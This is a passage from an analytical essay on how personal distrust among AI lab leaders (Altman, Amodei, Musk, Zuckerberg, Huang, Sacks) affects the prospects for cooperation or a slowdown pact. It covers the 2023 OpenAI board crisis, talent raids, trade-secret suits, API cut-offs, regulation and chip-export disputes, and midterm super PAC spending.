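Altman gave a general answer at the trial when Musk's lawyer asked whether he always told the truth. He said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," and seemed confused and hurt by the list of people who had called him a liar, Lopatto (2026) wrote. Toner had complained two years earlier that he could always explain each incident as innocuous or misinterpreted (Fortune, 2024). That could describe a skilled liar, but an honest man with a suspicious board would also have an innocent explanation for every incident.

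Sutskever now calls the board's process rushed and blames its inexperience. Fortune (2026) reported that he came to regret his part in it. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had learned no facts that changed his view of the safety review episode, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. This gave him little reason to hurt the company, so his testimony deserves some extra weight.

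He also said, about AGI leaders in general, not Altman in particular, that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at power, and that choosing that person will be like choosing between politicians.

### What the review concluded

After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, they found that a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board had caused the dismissal. They concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns, although the original announcement had described a "deliberative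 review process".

WilmerHale concluded that worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances had not led to the decision to remove Altman. Safety was still relevant because the directors doubted that Altman would tell them if a model was dangerous, although they apparently did not think that any particular model was.

That doubt matters for agreements between labs. The directors met Altman regularly and had the right to demand information from him, yet they still felt they could not rely on what he told them. A rival would see much less. But the directors had not used all their means of checking, and they fired him without first finding out how much of their distrust was justified. Toner testified, as Field and Lopatto reported, that they had not looked at Altman's or Brockman's personnel files.

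OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot judge whether the findings follow from the evidence. Zilis testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened, though her long association with Musk gave her an interest in the case. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes a joint statement by Toner and McCauley, who said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The new board unanimously backed Altman. It included D'Angelo, so at least one director who had lost confidence in Altman was prepared to work with him again. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which would give later directors more evidence than screenshots from a colleague.

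### Toner's paper

A month before the dismissal, Toner and her co-authors published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety. Sutskever had forgotten what the criticism was but remembered that the paper praised Anthropic. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish it, and at one point, while also hoping to remove Altman, he supported removing her from the board.

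Altman and Toner's dispute over the paper then became a dispute about honesty. According to Field and Lopatto, Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, and that director denied saying so. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* identifies her as McCauley. This allegation is more specific than most in the memo, since the directors could compare what each had heard, but it still depends on memories of a private conversation. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about it, he recalled discussing Toner's departure with Altman but none of the specifics.

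Most companies would be annoyed if a director publicly praised a competitor, so the quarrel over the paper can be explained without personal distrust. But it does suggest a difficulty for cooperation, because colleagues may see an independent director who is willing to give a rival credit as disloyal, even though she would be a useful go-between. OpenAI's lawyer was still pursuing this suspicion of disloyalty in 2025, when she asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, its link to Karnofsky, and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei.

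### The approach to Anthropic

A day or two after the dismissal, OpenAI's directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the companies and putting them in charge. Sutskever remembered both Amodeis and at least one other person from Anthropic being on the call.

The participants disagree about how the merger idea arose. Sutskever said it was Anthropic's proposal, though he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Toner has since written that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen", in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute. Reports from that week said OpenAI's board made the approach. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the directors raised a merger as part of their effort to persuade Dario Amodei to replace Altman. That is plausible, because they urgently needed a chief executive and Anthropic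 didn't.

Sutskever and Toner also disagree about how much support the merger had. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors as a lot more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner disputes that any of them supported a merger, and testified only that it was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Both could be describing the same call, since a director who was willing to listen might well have looked like a supporter to someone who strongly disliked the idea.

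Reuters reported that Amodei declined both the job and the merger. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic was excited at first but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks went on only "extremely briefly". He did not know what the obstacles were. One may have been that OpenAI's staff were preparing to leave, so Anthropic might have merged with a company that had lost most of its people. Another may have been that Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, while Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, so at least three competing companies would have had an interest in the terms.

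Personal history is a poor explanation for the merger's failure. Amodei had left OpenAI unwilling to report to Altman or work with Brockman, and the board had just removed both men as directors. If he had resented OpenAI as a whole, he would have had no reason to join the call. He seems to have distrusted particular people, and a merger could be discussed within about a day of their removal. It probably failed for reasons that would also have stopped two friendly companies. Sutskever's opposition may have been personal, since the only reason he gave was that he "just didn't want to", but he was one of four directors and presumably could not have stopped the other three.

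The history between the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic determined what kind of cooperation was proposed. OpenAI had written in 2019 that it was willing to merge with a like-minded organization to avoid a race, but the merger with Anthropic came up because OpenAI's board had no chief executive. The merger would have put one side in charge of both companies, so even if it had succeeded, it would have been weak evidence that Altman and Amodei could keep an agreement as rivals.

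### New companies and later agreements

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence the same year. Asked why he had left, he said he had "a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company, and did not mention Altman. By the time of the deposition he had not spoken to Altman for about a year, but the reason he gave for leaving would have applied under any chief executive.

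Murati continued to complain about Altman after his return, so distrust probably influenced her departure from OpenAI, though her testimony was about his management rather than her reasons for leaving. She founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and some of its staff have since gone back to OpenAI.

Distrust can explain why someone leaves a company, but not why they start a competitor instead of joining one. Starting one also requires investors, and Safe Superintelligence's high valuation suggests that a well-known researcher with no grievance could have raised the money.

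New companies also make it harder to reach an agreement that every lab must join. In the earlier example, adding two rivals, even friendly ones with a 0.9 chance each of cooperating, would lower the chance of full cooperation from 0.66 to 0.53. But neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines is among the five frontier labs, and a pact to slow the most capable models could start without them. The split that created Anthropic more clearly added a necessary party, because Anthropic grew into a company that no serious pact could leave out.

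Nobody can be sure which small company will do the same. A pact could allow for this by applying to any developer whose models reach a stated level of capability, so small labs would not have to sign at the start. Someone would still have to find out when a lab had reached that level. When Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever what his company was for, Sutskever said it was "a new and different kind of research", and when pressed, that he had a new idea and wanted to try it.

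## Talent raids, trade-secret suits and access cut-offs

Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, within about a year. Meta had tried to buy the company and, when it refused, hired Gross instead, according to *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* (Shibu, 2025). Zuckerberg wanted around 50 people for a new superintelligence team. Meta had just invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, partly to bring in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

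Zuckerberg and Altman had no failed partnership in their past, so Zuckerberg's dispute with OpenAI gives some idea of how much hostility ordinary competition can produce.

### Meta's offers to OpenAI's researchers

In mid-June 2025 Altman said on his brother Jack's podcast that Meta had offered many OpenAI staff "$100 million signing bonuses, more than that comp per year". He said he was glad that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far. Later that month Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office, announced they were joining Meta. Beyer called the $100 million figure "fake news" (Gerut, 2025, *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water*). When someone suggested online that Altman had named a huge sum to make real offers look stingy, Beyer agreed that it was "a brilliant move".

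Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told a company meeting that "Sam is just being dishonest here". He objected mainly to the suggestion that Meta was offering such sums to everyone, and conceded that a few leadership roles "command a premium". A Meta spokesman called the reports of its pay false.

The reported figures suggest that Altman exaggerated, because they are for total pay to a few people, while he had spoken of signing bonuses for a lot of them. They also suggest that Meta was offering some very large packages. The technology writer Siegler quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Zuckerberg had offered $100 million packages to some people. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites Bloomberg's figure of $200 million over several years for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large AI models. Over four years, that would be $50 million a year, about twice what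 Meta paid its chief operating officer in 2024.

So Bosworth had some grounds for his accusation. But any employer trying to keep its staff might exaggerate a competitor's offers, and Altman's remark is weak evidence of how he would treat a signed agreement.

By 28 June, the press had reported eight OpenAI researchers leaving for Meta in about a week. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", Axios (2025) reported. He promised to fight to keep people, within limits. The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* also quotes him as saying that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp", or adjusting pay.

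Chen's comparison with burglary is hard to take literally, because companies don't own their researchers. OpenAI had itself hired the three Zurich researchers from Google DeepMind only six months earlier.

Altman also wrote to staff. In a memo quoted in Futurism's *Leaky Ship*, he claimed that Meta had failed to get its top choices and "had to go quite far down their list", and he predicted that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’* pointed out a double standard in the memo, which warned of "very deep cultural problems" at Meta but also told staff that OpenAI was reviewing their pay.

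Many of the people Meta wanted stayed where they were. Chen later said that Meta had tried to recruit half of his direct reports and that all of them had declined. He also claimed that Zuckerberg had personally cooked soup and delivered it to researchers he hoped to recruit. Fortune (2025) reported that Chen was not joking.

Meta also had trouble keeping the people it hired. Gizmodo cites a count of at least eight departures from the superintelligence team about two months into the hiring campaign, which a Meta spokesperson called normal. Some of the eight had worked at Meta for years, and the superintelligence organization was larger than its core team of 50, so the count doesn't give a retention rate for the new recruits. Ethan Knight left for OpenAI after a few weeks. Pang followed him in February 2026, seven months after joining Meta, according to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M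 Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026).

### People who kept moving

Meta reportedly hired five members of the founding team at Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, including the co-founder Andrew Tulloch, and OpenAI recruited some of the lab's senior people, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*. Murati also hired from competitors. She replaced her chief technology officer with Soumith Chintala of Meta, who created the widely used AI software PyTorch. Despite the departures, her company grew to about 130 people.

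Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024 to join Murati and returned to OpenAI early in 2026. In August he moved to Meta, where he reports to Wang (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Murati had testified that Altman undermined her. Metz was willing to work for Altman again, whatever he thought of him.

| Researcher | Employers, in order |
|---|---|
| Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov, Xiaohua Zhai | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta |
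| Ruoming Pang | Google, Apple, Meta, OpenAI |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI, Meta |
| Joshua Gross | Meta, OpenAI, Thinking Machines, Meta |
| Noam Shazeer | Google, Character.AI, Google, OpenAI |

Tulloch did not stay at Meta either. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported in September that he had delayed his departure until the company launched its new models. He apparently felt some obligation to his colleagues or the project even as he was leaving.

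### What a trade-secret claim must show

A lab in California can do little to stop a researcher from joining a competitor. Many other places let employers enforce non-compete clauses, in which staff promise not to work for a rival for some period after leaving, but California law voids nearly all of them. The law does protect an employer's confidential information, so a lab that wants to sue a rival over its hiring will often have to argue that the rival hired people to get the lab's secrets.

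To win a trade-secret claim, a company has to prove roughly the following:

- The information was secret, was valuable because competitors did not have it, and the company took reasonable steps to protect it.
- The defendant acquired, disclosed or used the information improperly. If the defendant is the new employer, it must have known, or had reason to know, that the information was improperly obtained.

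An engineer's general skill and experience are not trade secrets. Copied source code is an easy case, but it is much less clear how to treat an engineer's memory that a certain way of training a model failed. He can hardly forget it when he changes jobs, and his new employer may benefit without asking him anything improper.

A lawsuit can also hurt a competitor even if it fails. The competitor's recruits may worry about being sued themselves, and its lawyers may tell managers to be careful about what they ask new staff.

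### xAI's suit against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to hire xAI's engineers and obtain confidential information about its chatbot Grok, including source code. The Free Press Journal identifies Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI, as the central figure. In a separate case, xAI also sued an engineer who had intended to join OpenAI.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI had identified no misconduct by OpenAI and had pointed only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

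The amended complaint concentrated on OpenAI's recruitment of one engineer, Li. The dispute involved a presentation made during recruitment (Daily Journal's *OpenAI defeats xAI trade secrets case over recruiting presentation* (2026)). On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time permanently. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so (Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). She also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)).

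xAI's case therefore fell short on OpenAI's own conduct. A judge who rules this early generally assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Lin ruled that the link to OpenAI was too weak even on xAI's account, without deciding whether Li took anything from xAI. *OpenAI beats xAI trade secret suit* (Swift, 2026) reported that she considered another amendment "futile".

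When eight researchers left OpenAI for Meta in June 2025, OpenAI responded with angry memos and a review of pay. xAI sued OpenAI after eight of its employees left to work there. Musk was already suing OpenAI over its founding, and that feud may have influenced xAI's decision to sue. But xAI also believed that one of its engineers had given away secrets, and it might have sued any company over that, even without a feud. OpenAI's leaders made no such accusation in their memos about Meta.

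The threat of a suit makes ordinary conversation with a former colleague feel dangerous, so Lin's distinction between talking about past work and encouraging theft could help researchers at different labs who want to discuss safety. But a lab might want to keep a safety problem in an unreleased model secret, and a researcher who described it to a friend at another lab could still get into trouble. A written agreement between the labs on what their staff may share would protect people better than a ruling about recruitment.

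### Cutting off access to models

Labs also sell their models to other companies, including some competitors. A customer's software usually connects to a model through an application programming interface (API), and the lab can shut that connection off.

In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding assistant that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy for $3 billion. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*). He added that computing power was scarce and Anthropic preferred to use it for lasting partnerships. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that he got less than five days' notice before his company lost nearly all the capacity it bought directly from Anthropic (DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access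 to Claude*). OpenAI did not buy Windsurf, and Mohan went to Google DeepMind.

On 1 August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare Claude with its own models at coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had also used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, in violation of Anthropic's terms. Those terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products or to reverse-engineer it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI called its testing "industry standard" and the decision disappointing.

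Both descriptions may be accurate. A lab can learn a lot about its own model by comparing it with a competitor's, and it can use what it learns to make a better product. Anthropic had just accused OpenAI of breaking a contract, but it said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, as The American Bazaar reported. Anthropic seems to have recognized that some of this testing was useful.

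OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor, another coding tool, after SpaceX bought the company behind it for $60 billion. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract, proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, and said Cursor would not get its future models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, "based on our experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI added that its new model, Astra, gave it more responsibility for how customers used its technology.

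| Supplier and customer | Stated reason | Accusation of a past breach | Reason that would apply to any rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025 | OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf, and computing power was scarce | None | Reluctance to supply a competitor |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI's staff had used Claude Code against the terms | Against OpenAI | Reluctance to help a competitor prepare a new model |
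| OpenAI and Cursor, August 2026 | Musk's companies had violated contracts | Against Twitter and xAI | Cursor competes with OpenAI's Codex |

The Cursor decision is the clearest case so far of a company openly citing personal distrust as its reason for ending an agreement. OpenAI said it normally writes custom contracts to make large partners comply, but it apparently thought no contract with Musk would be good enough.

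A simpler explanation is commercial. Analysts at the market research firm IDC argue in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that OpenAI is using access to its models as a competitive weapon, and that the withdrawal strengthens Codex. Anthropic had already cut off Windsurf, another coding tool, as soon as a competitor seemed likely to own it, without accusing anyone of cheating. I think OpenAI would at least have considered the same step if Google had bought Cursor.

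The notice periods don't fit the distrust explanation very well either. OpenAI accused Cursor's new owner of repeated violations but offered Cursor 76 days' notice, which it said was the maximum under the contract. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days, by Mohan's account, without accusing it of any violations. Developers can also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts, according to IDC.

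Still, the contract's terms may have given distrust more influence. OpenAI had only a limited time to cancel after the change of ownership, so it had to judge Musk largely on his record rather than wait to see how SpaceX behaved. A longer period, or a right to inspect how Cursor used the models, would have let it judge SpaceX on its conduct. OpenAI's own record with such terms is also disputed, since Anthropic had accused it of a breach a year earlier.

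### What researchers take with them

Researchers who change labs can spread knowledge that makes cooperation easier. Someone who worked at a competitor last year has a fair idea of whether its safety tests are serious and whether its managers override them. These general impressions are an informal kind of verification, and lawyers can't easily stop a new employee from bringing them along.

Movement between OpenAI and Anthropic, however, seems to favor Anthropic. VietTimes' *Vì sao hàng loạt nhân tài công nghệ rời bỏ Google, Meta* says the investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were about eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. It also reports that by June 2026 more than 15 former key OpenAI employees held important positions at Anthropic, seven of them from OpenAI's safety teams. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May.

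These figures are second-hand, and the ratio does not show how many people moved or why. A larger company tends to lose more people to a smaller one than it gains from it. But if the imbalance is real, Anthropic has many employees who used to work at OpenAI and chose to leave, while OpenAI has few who used to work at Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees could make Anthropic better informed about OpenAI. But people who quit a company probably judge it more harshly than those who stay, so they could also lower Anthropic's estimate of the chance that OpenAI would keep a pact.

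Researchers' mobility also makes it riskier for a lab to slow down alone. If one lab paused its most ambitious project and the others did not, researchers who wanted to work on the most capable models could leave for a competitor within weeks. A lab that could lose people as well as time would need to trust its rivals more before agreeing to pause. But if enough researchers wanted a slowdown, a lab that broke a pact might lose them instead. OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 that a threat to leave together can reverse a board's decision. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt inside their own companies, so staff pressure is at least possible on matters other than who runs the company.

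Some departures are cordial, at least in public. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind most language models. He left for OpenAI less than two years later, in June 2026. He wrote that he was incredibly proud of the team at Google, and Google said it was grateful for his contributions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI adds Google Gemini co-lead as competition for AI talent intensifies*. Google's statement was public, unlike Chen's burglary remark, which was meant for his own staff, so people inside Google may have been just as angry.

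The three Zurich researchers moved together from Google DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Meta, and they presumably still know people at both of the labs they left. These contacts could help clear up a misunderstanding about a technical problem, but researchers do not decide whether their companies sign a pact or keep to it.

### When chief executives got along

Good relations between chief executives can also lead to the wrong kind of cooperation. In the 2000s Apple, Google and several other technology companies agreed not to approach each other's employees. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google, sat on Apple's board for part of that time. When a Google recruiter contacted an Apple engineer in 2007, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, complained directly to Schmidt, and Google fired the recruiter. The Justice Department sued six of the companies in 2010, alleging that such agreements illegally restrained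 competition for workers. The companies settled without admitting they had broken the law.

Rapport clearly helped, since a short message between two men was enough to enforce the deal. But the circumstances also favored cooperation. Each company saved money on pay and kept its engineers, and cheating was hard to hide because an engineer might tell his manager about a recruiter's call. Employees bore most of the cost and had no say in the deal. Companies whose leaders disliked each other might have found the same bargain attractive.

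Even if Altman and Zuckerberg became friends, the frontier labs could not lawfully agree to stop recruiting each other's staff today, so their talent raids are poor evidence that they cannot cooperate. An agreement to slow AI development would raise a similar antitrust question, partly because it could save the labs a lot of money on computing power. To distinguish the agreement from a cartel, they would need to show how its limits protect the public and leave researchers free to change jobs while those limits last.

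## Public clashes over regulation, political money and chip exports

Frontier labs might break antitrust law by agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not by obeying a law that slowed all of them, so leaders who distrust each other could ask a government to set the limits. The labs have lobbied over AI laws since 2025, often on opposite sides, and their leaders have also fought over chip exports and elections. Amodei took part in all of these disputes. Some of his opponents were former colleagues from OpenAI and others had no history with him, and comparing the two groups makes it easier to see how much that history matters.

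### The moratorium and SB 53

In June 2025 the US Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, meant to prevent inconsistent state laws that could hold American companies back against China. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported that Amodei, in a New York Times op-ed, called this motive understandable but thought the ban "far too blunt an instrument". He believed AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and Congress had no federal plan to replace the state laws. He proposed a national standard, which could supersede state laws, requiring developers to disclose how they test their models and what they do about the risks. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to drop the ban.

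In September Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, a California bill that would require large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The bill would also fine them for breaking their published commitments. Anthropic's best argument was that without a law, labs might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with each other, but a lab loses nothing by disclosing its risks if its rivals have to do the same. The fines would also reduce how much each lab needs to trust its rivals.

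OpenAI (2025) had taken a different position in August, when it urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to harmonize the state's rules with national and international ones. It warned that some of the 1,000 bills then in state legislatures could slow innovation without improving safety. In its letter, which PYMNTS quoted, OpenAI proposed that California presume a company compliant if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, which OpenAI had just announced it would sign. The proposal was reasonable, because reporting the same risk to two governments can waste engineers' time without making anyone safer. But it would also have let OpenAI satisfy California with a promise it had already made to Europe, and California would have had to rely largely on Europe to enforce that promise.

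Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September, and OpenAI then said it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic was the only major AI company that had publicly supported the bill, so OpenAI's reluctance was normal for the industry. Enmity isn't needed to explain it, since companies whose leaders had no quarrel with Amodei also withheld public support.

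Anthropic's support didn't require much sacrifice, since it already did most of what the bill required. Its view of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, is more informative. Amodei told KQED that he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because its precise tests would be too rigid and soon out of date. A company trying to burden its competitors with paperwork would have had reason to prefer SB 1047, the stricter bill. But Anthropic was more enthusiastic about the later bill, which was also easier for it to follow.

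### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's AI czar until March 2026. He said on a podcast in May 2025 that Amodei exaggerated legitimate concerns and had an agenda, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. He repeated the charge in August and September 2026.

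Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its biggest companies, gets a regulator to serve its interests instead of the public's. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk carriers (major airlines) in 40 years. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* cites the earlier case of Chicago's large meatpackers, which supported federal inspection, got the Treasury to keep paying for it, and benefited when the rules also bound their smaller competitors. Bad meat was a real danger, so Amodei could be right about the dangers of AI and Sacks could still be right about regulatory capture.

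The economic argument is that an audit costs about the same whatever the size of the company. A hypothetical $5 million audit would take less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million. Liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product causes. Townhall points out that Amodei's September essay on slowing down asked for audits but did not mention product liability. Sacks also doubts that the auditors would be independent. He says METR, the evaluation group Amodei named as a possible auditor, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

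Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Sacks's attack perplexing and said that simple rules could include thresholds to protect start-ups. SB 53 has such a threshold, based on the computing power used to train a model. This protects small companies today, but a growing company would have to start paying to comply at about the time it became a threat to Anthropic. Townhall considers Meta the most exposed competitor because its open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. But Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year and can afford auditors. An approval agency might be a bigger problem for Meta, because it can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

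An episode in June 2026 is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic expects to control its regulators. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked everyone because it could not check its users' citizenship, and that the company says it had about 90 minutes' warning. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic (2026) was still arguing that governments should have a way to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. That position could still have been partly self-interested, because a law with clear procedures would be easier to live with than another sudden order.

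Sacks has interests of his own, since venture capitalists fund the kind of start-ups he says regulation would hurt. He also objects on principle, and in November he predicted that a federal department with power over model releases would use it to censor the models' output. He could believe that regardless of his opinion of Amodei. The two men never ran a company together, but Sacks has questioned Amodei's honesty about as bluntly as any of Amodei's former colleagues.

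In September Sacks told Amodei and Altman to slow down without first asking for regulation or changes to antitrust law. If they didn't, he wrote in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". But a sincere lab could also refuse to slow down, for fear of losing ground to a rival that kept going. Sacks answers that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so only those two need to agree. If he is right, a pact is easier in one way, because each lab has to trust only one other. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.67, a lab that gives its only partner a 0.9 chance of cooperating should sign. But if Amodei gives Altman a 0.5 chance, the pact fails, and Sacks has ruled out the regulator who might have made up for the missing trust.

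### Amodei, Huang and chips for China

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most leading AI companies use. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and suggested that Amodei thought AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying anything like that and called the claim an outrageous lie. In January 2026, after the Trump administration had decided to allow sales of more powerful Nvidia chips to China, Amodei compared such exports to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) quotes the comparison as an example of Anthropic's scare tactics.

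In arguing for chip sales to China, Huang assumes that Chinese companies will get chips from somewhere. If they can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers, and their money will pay for better Chinese chips. Chinese programmers who use Nvidia's chips write software for them, which ties them to an American product and gives the United States some leverage. By this reasoning, a ban would give up revenue and influence in return for a short delay.

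Amodei's argument depends on China being short of advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of them, and if China can't make enough itself, every chip Nvidia sells there helps Chinese labs catch up. In its July post, Anthropic called the lead of America and its allies "tenuous" and asked for tighter controls on chips and the equipment for making them. The equipment matters because China would find it harder to replace Nvidia's chips without it.

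The two men mainly disagree about how quickly China could make good substitute chips. Huang's policy looks better if it would take two years, and Amodei's looks better if it would take ten. Better relations between them would not settle that question. Amodei's comparison of chips to nuclear weapons doesn't help much either, since chips have many peaceful uses.

Each company's position suits its commercial interests. Nvidia makes money on chips it sells in China, while Anthropic benefits if Chinese competitors are short of computing power. Wilcox also accuses Anthropic of fearing the cheap open models that Huang champions. However, in November 2025 Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to buying computing power that runs on Nvidia's chips. Amodei made the North Korea comparison two months later. Insulting a major supplier and investor was commercially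 risky, so he probably believes what he says about exports.

Amodei and Huang accused each other of bad faith even though they had never founded anything together. Their insults in 2025 did not prevent a multibillion-dollar deal a few months later. That deal needed relatively little trust because each side can see whether the chips and the money arrive. A slowdown would require more, because each lab would have to know whether its rivals had really slowed their work inside their own data centres.

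Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 amid reports about his private life, including that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Nvidia reinstated him as president, chief executive and director a little over a week later, on 23 November. According to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, Trump had called for his return and said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by him, but also wanted Nvidia to continue investigating its compliance with export controls. The board set up a committee of independent directors to oversee compliance, as Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review* reported. Huang still speaks for Nvidia on exports, but under closer supervision.

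### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC, started in August 2025 and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Public First started some months later to counter it. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, has ties to one Democratic and one Republican super PAC, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

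| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money from the OpenAI side | $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman; $50 million from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, an investor in OpenAI | None known |
| Money from the Anthropic side | None known | $40 million from Anthropic to the nonprofit arm; $1 million from Dario Amodei |
| Policy | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter rules, with states free to act until Congress passes stronger safeguards |
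| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The $50 million figure comes from Federal Election Commission records cited in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the spending totals and election results. Leading the Future's better success rate is not very impressive, because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

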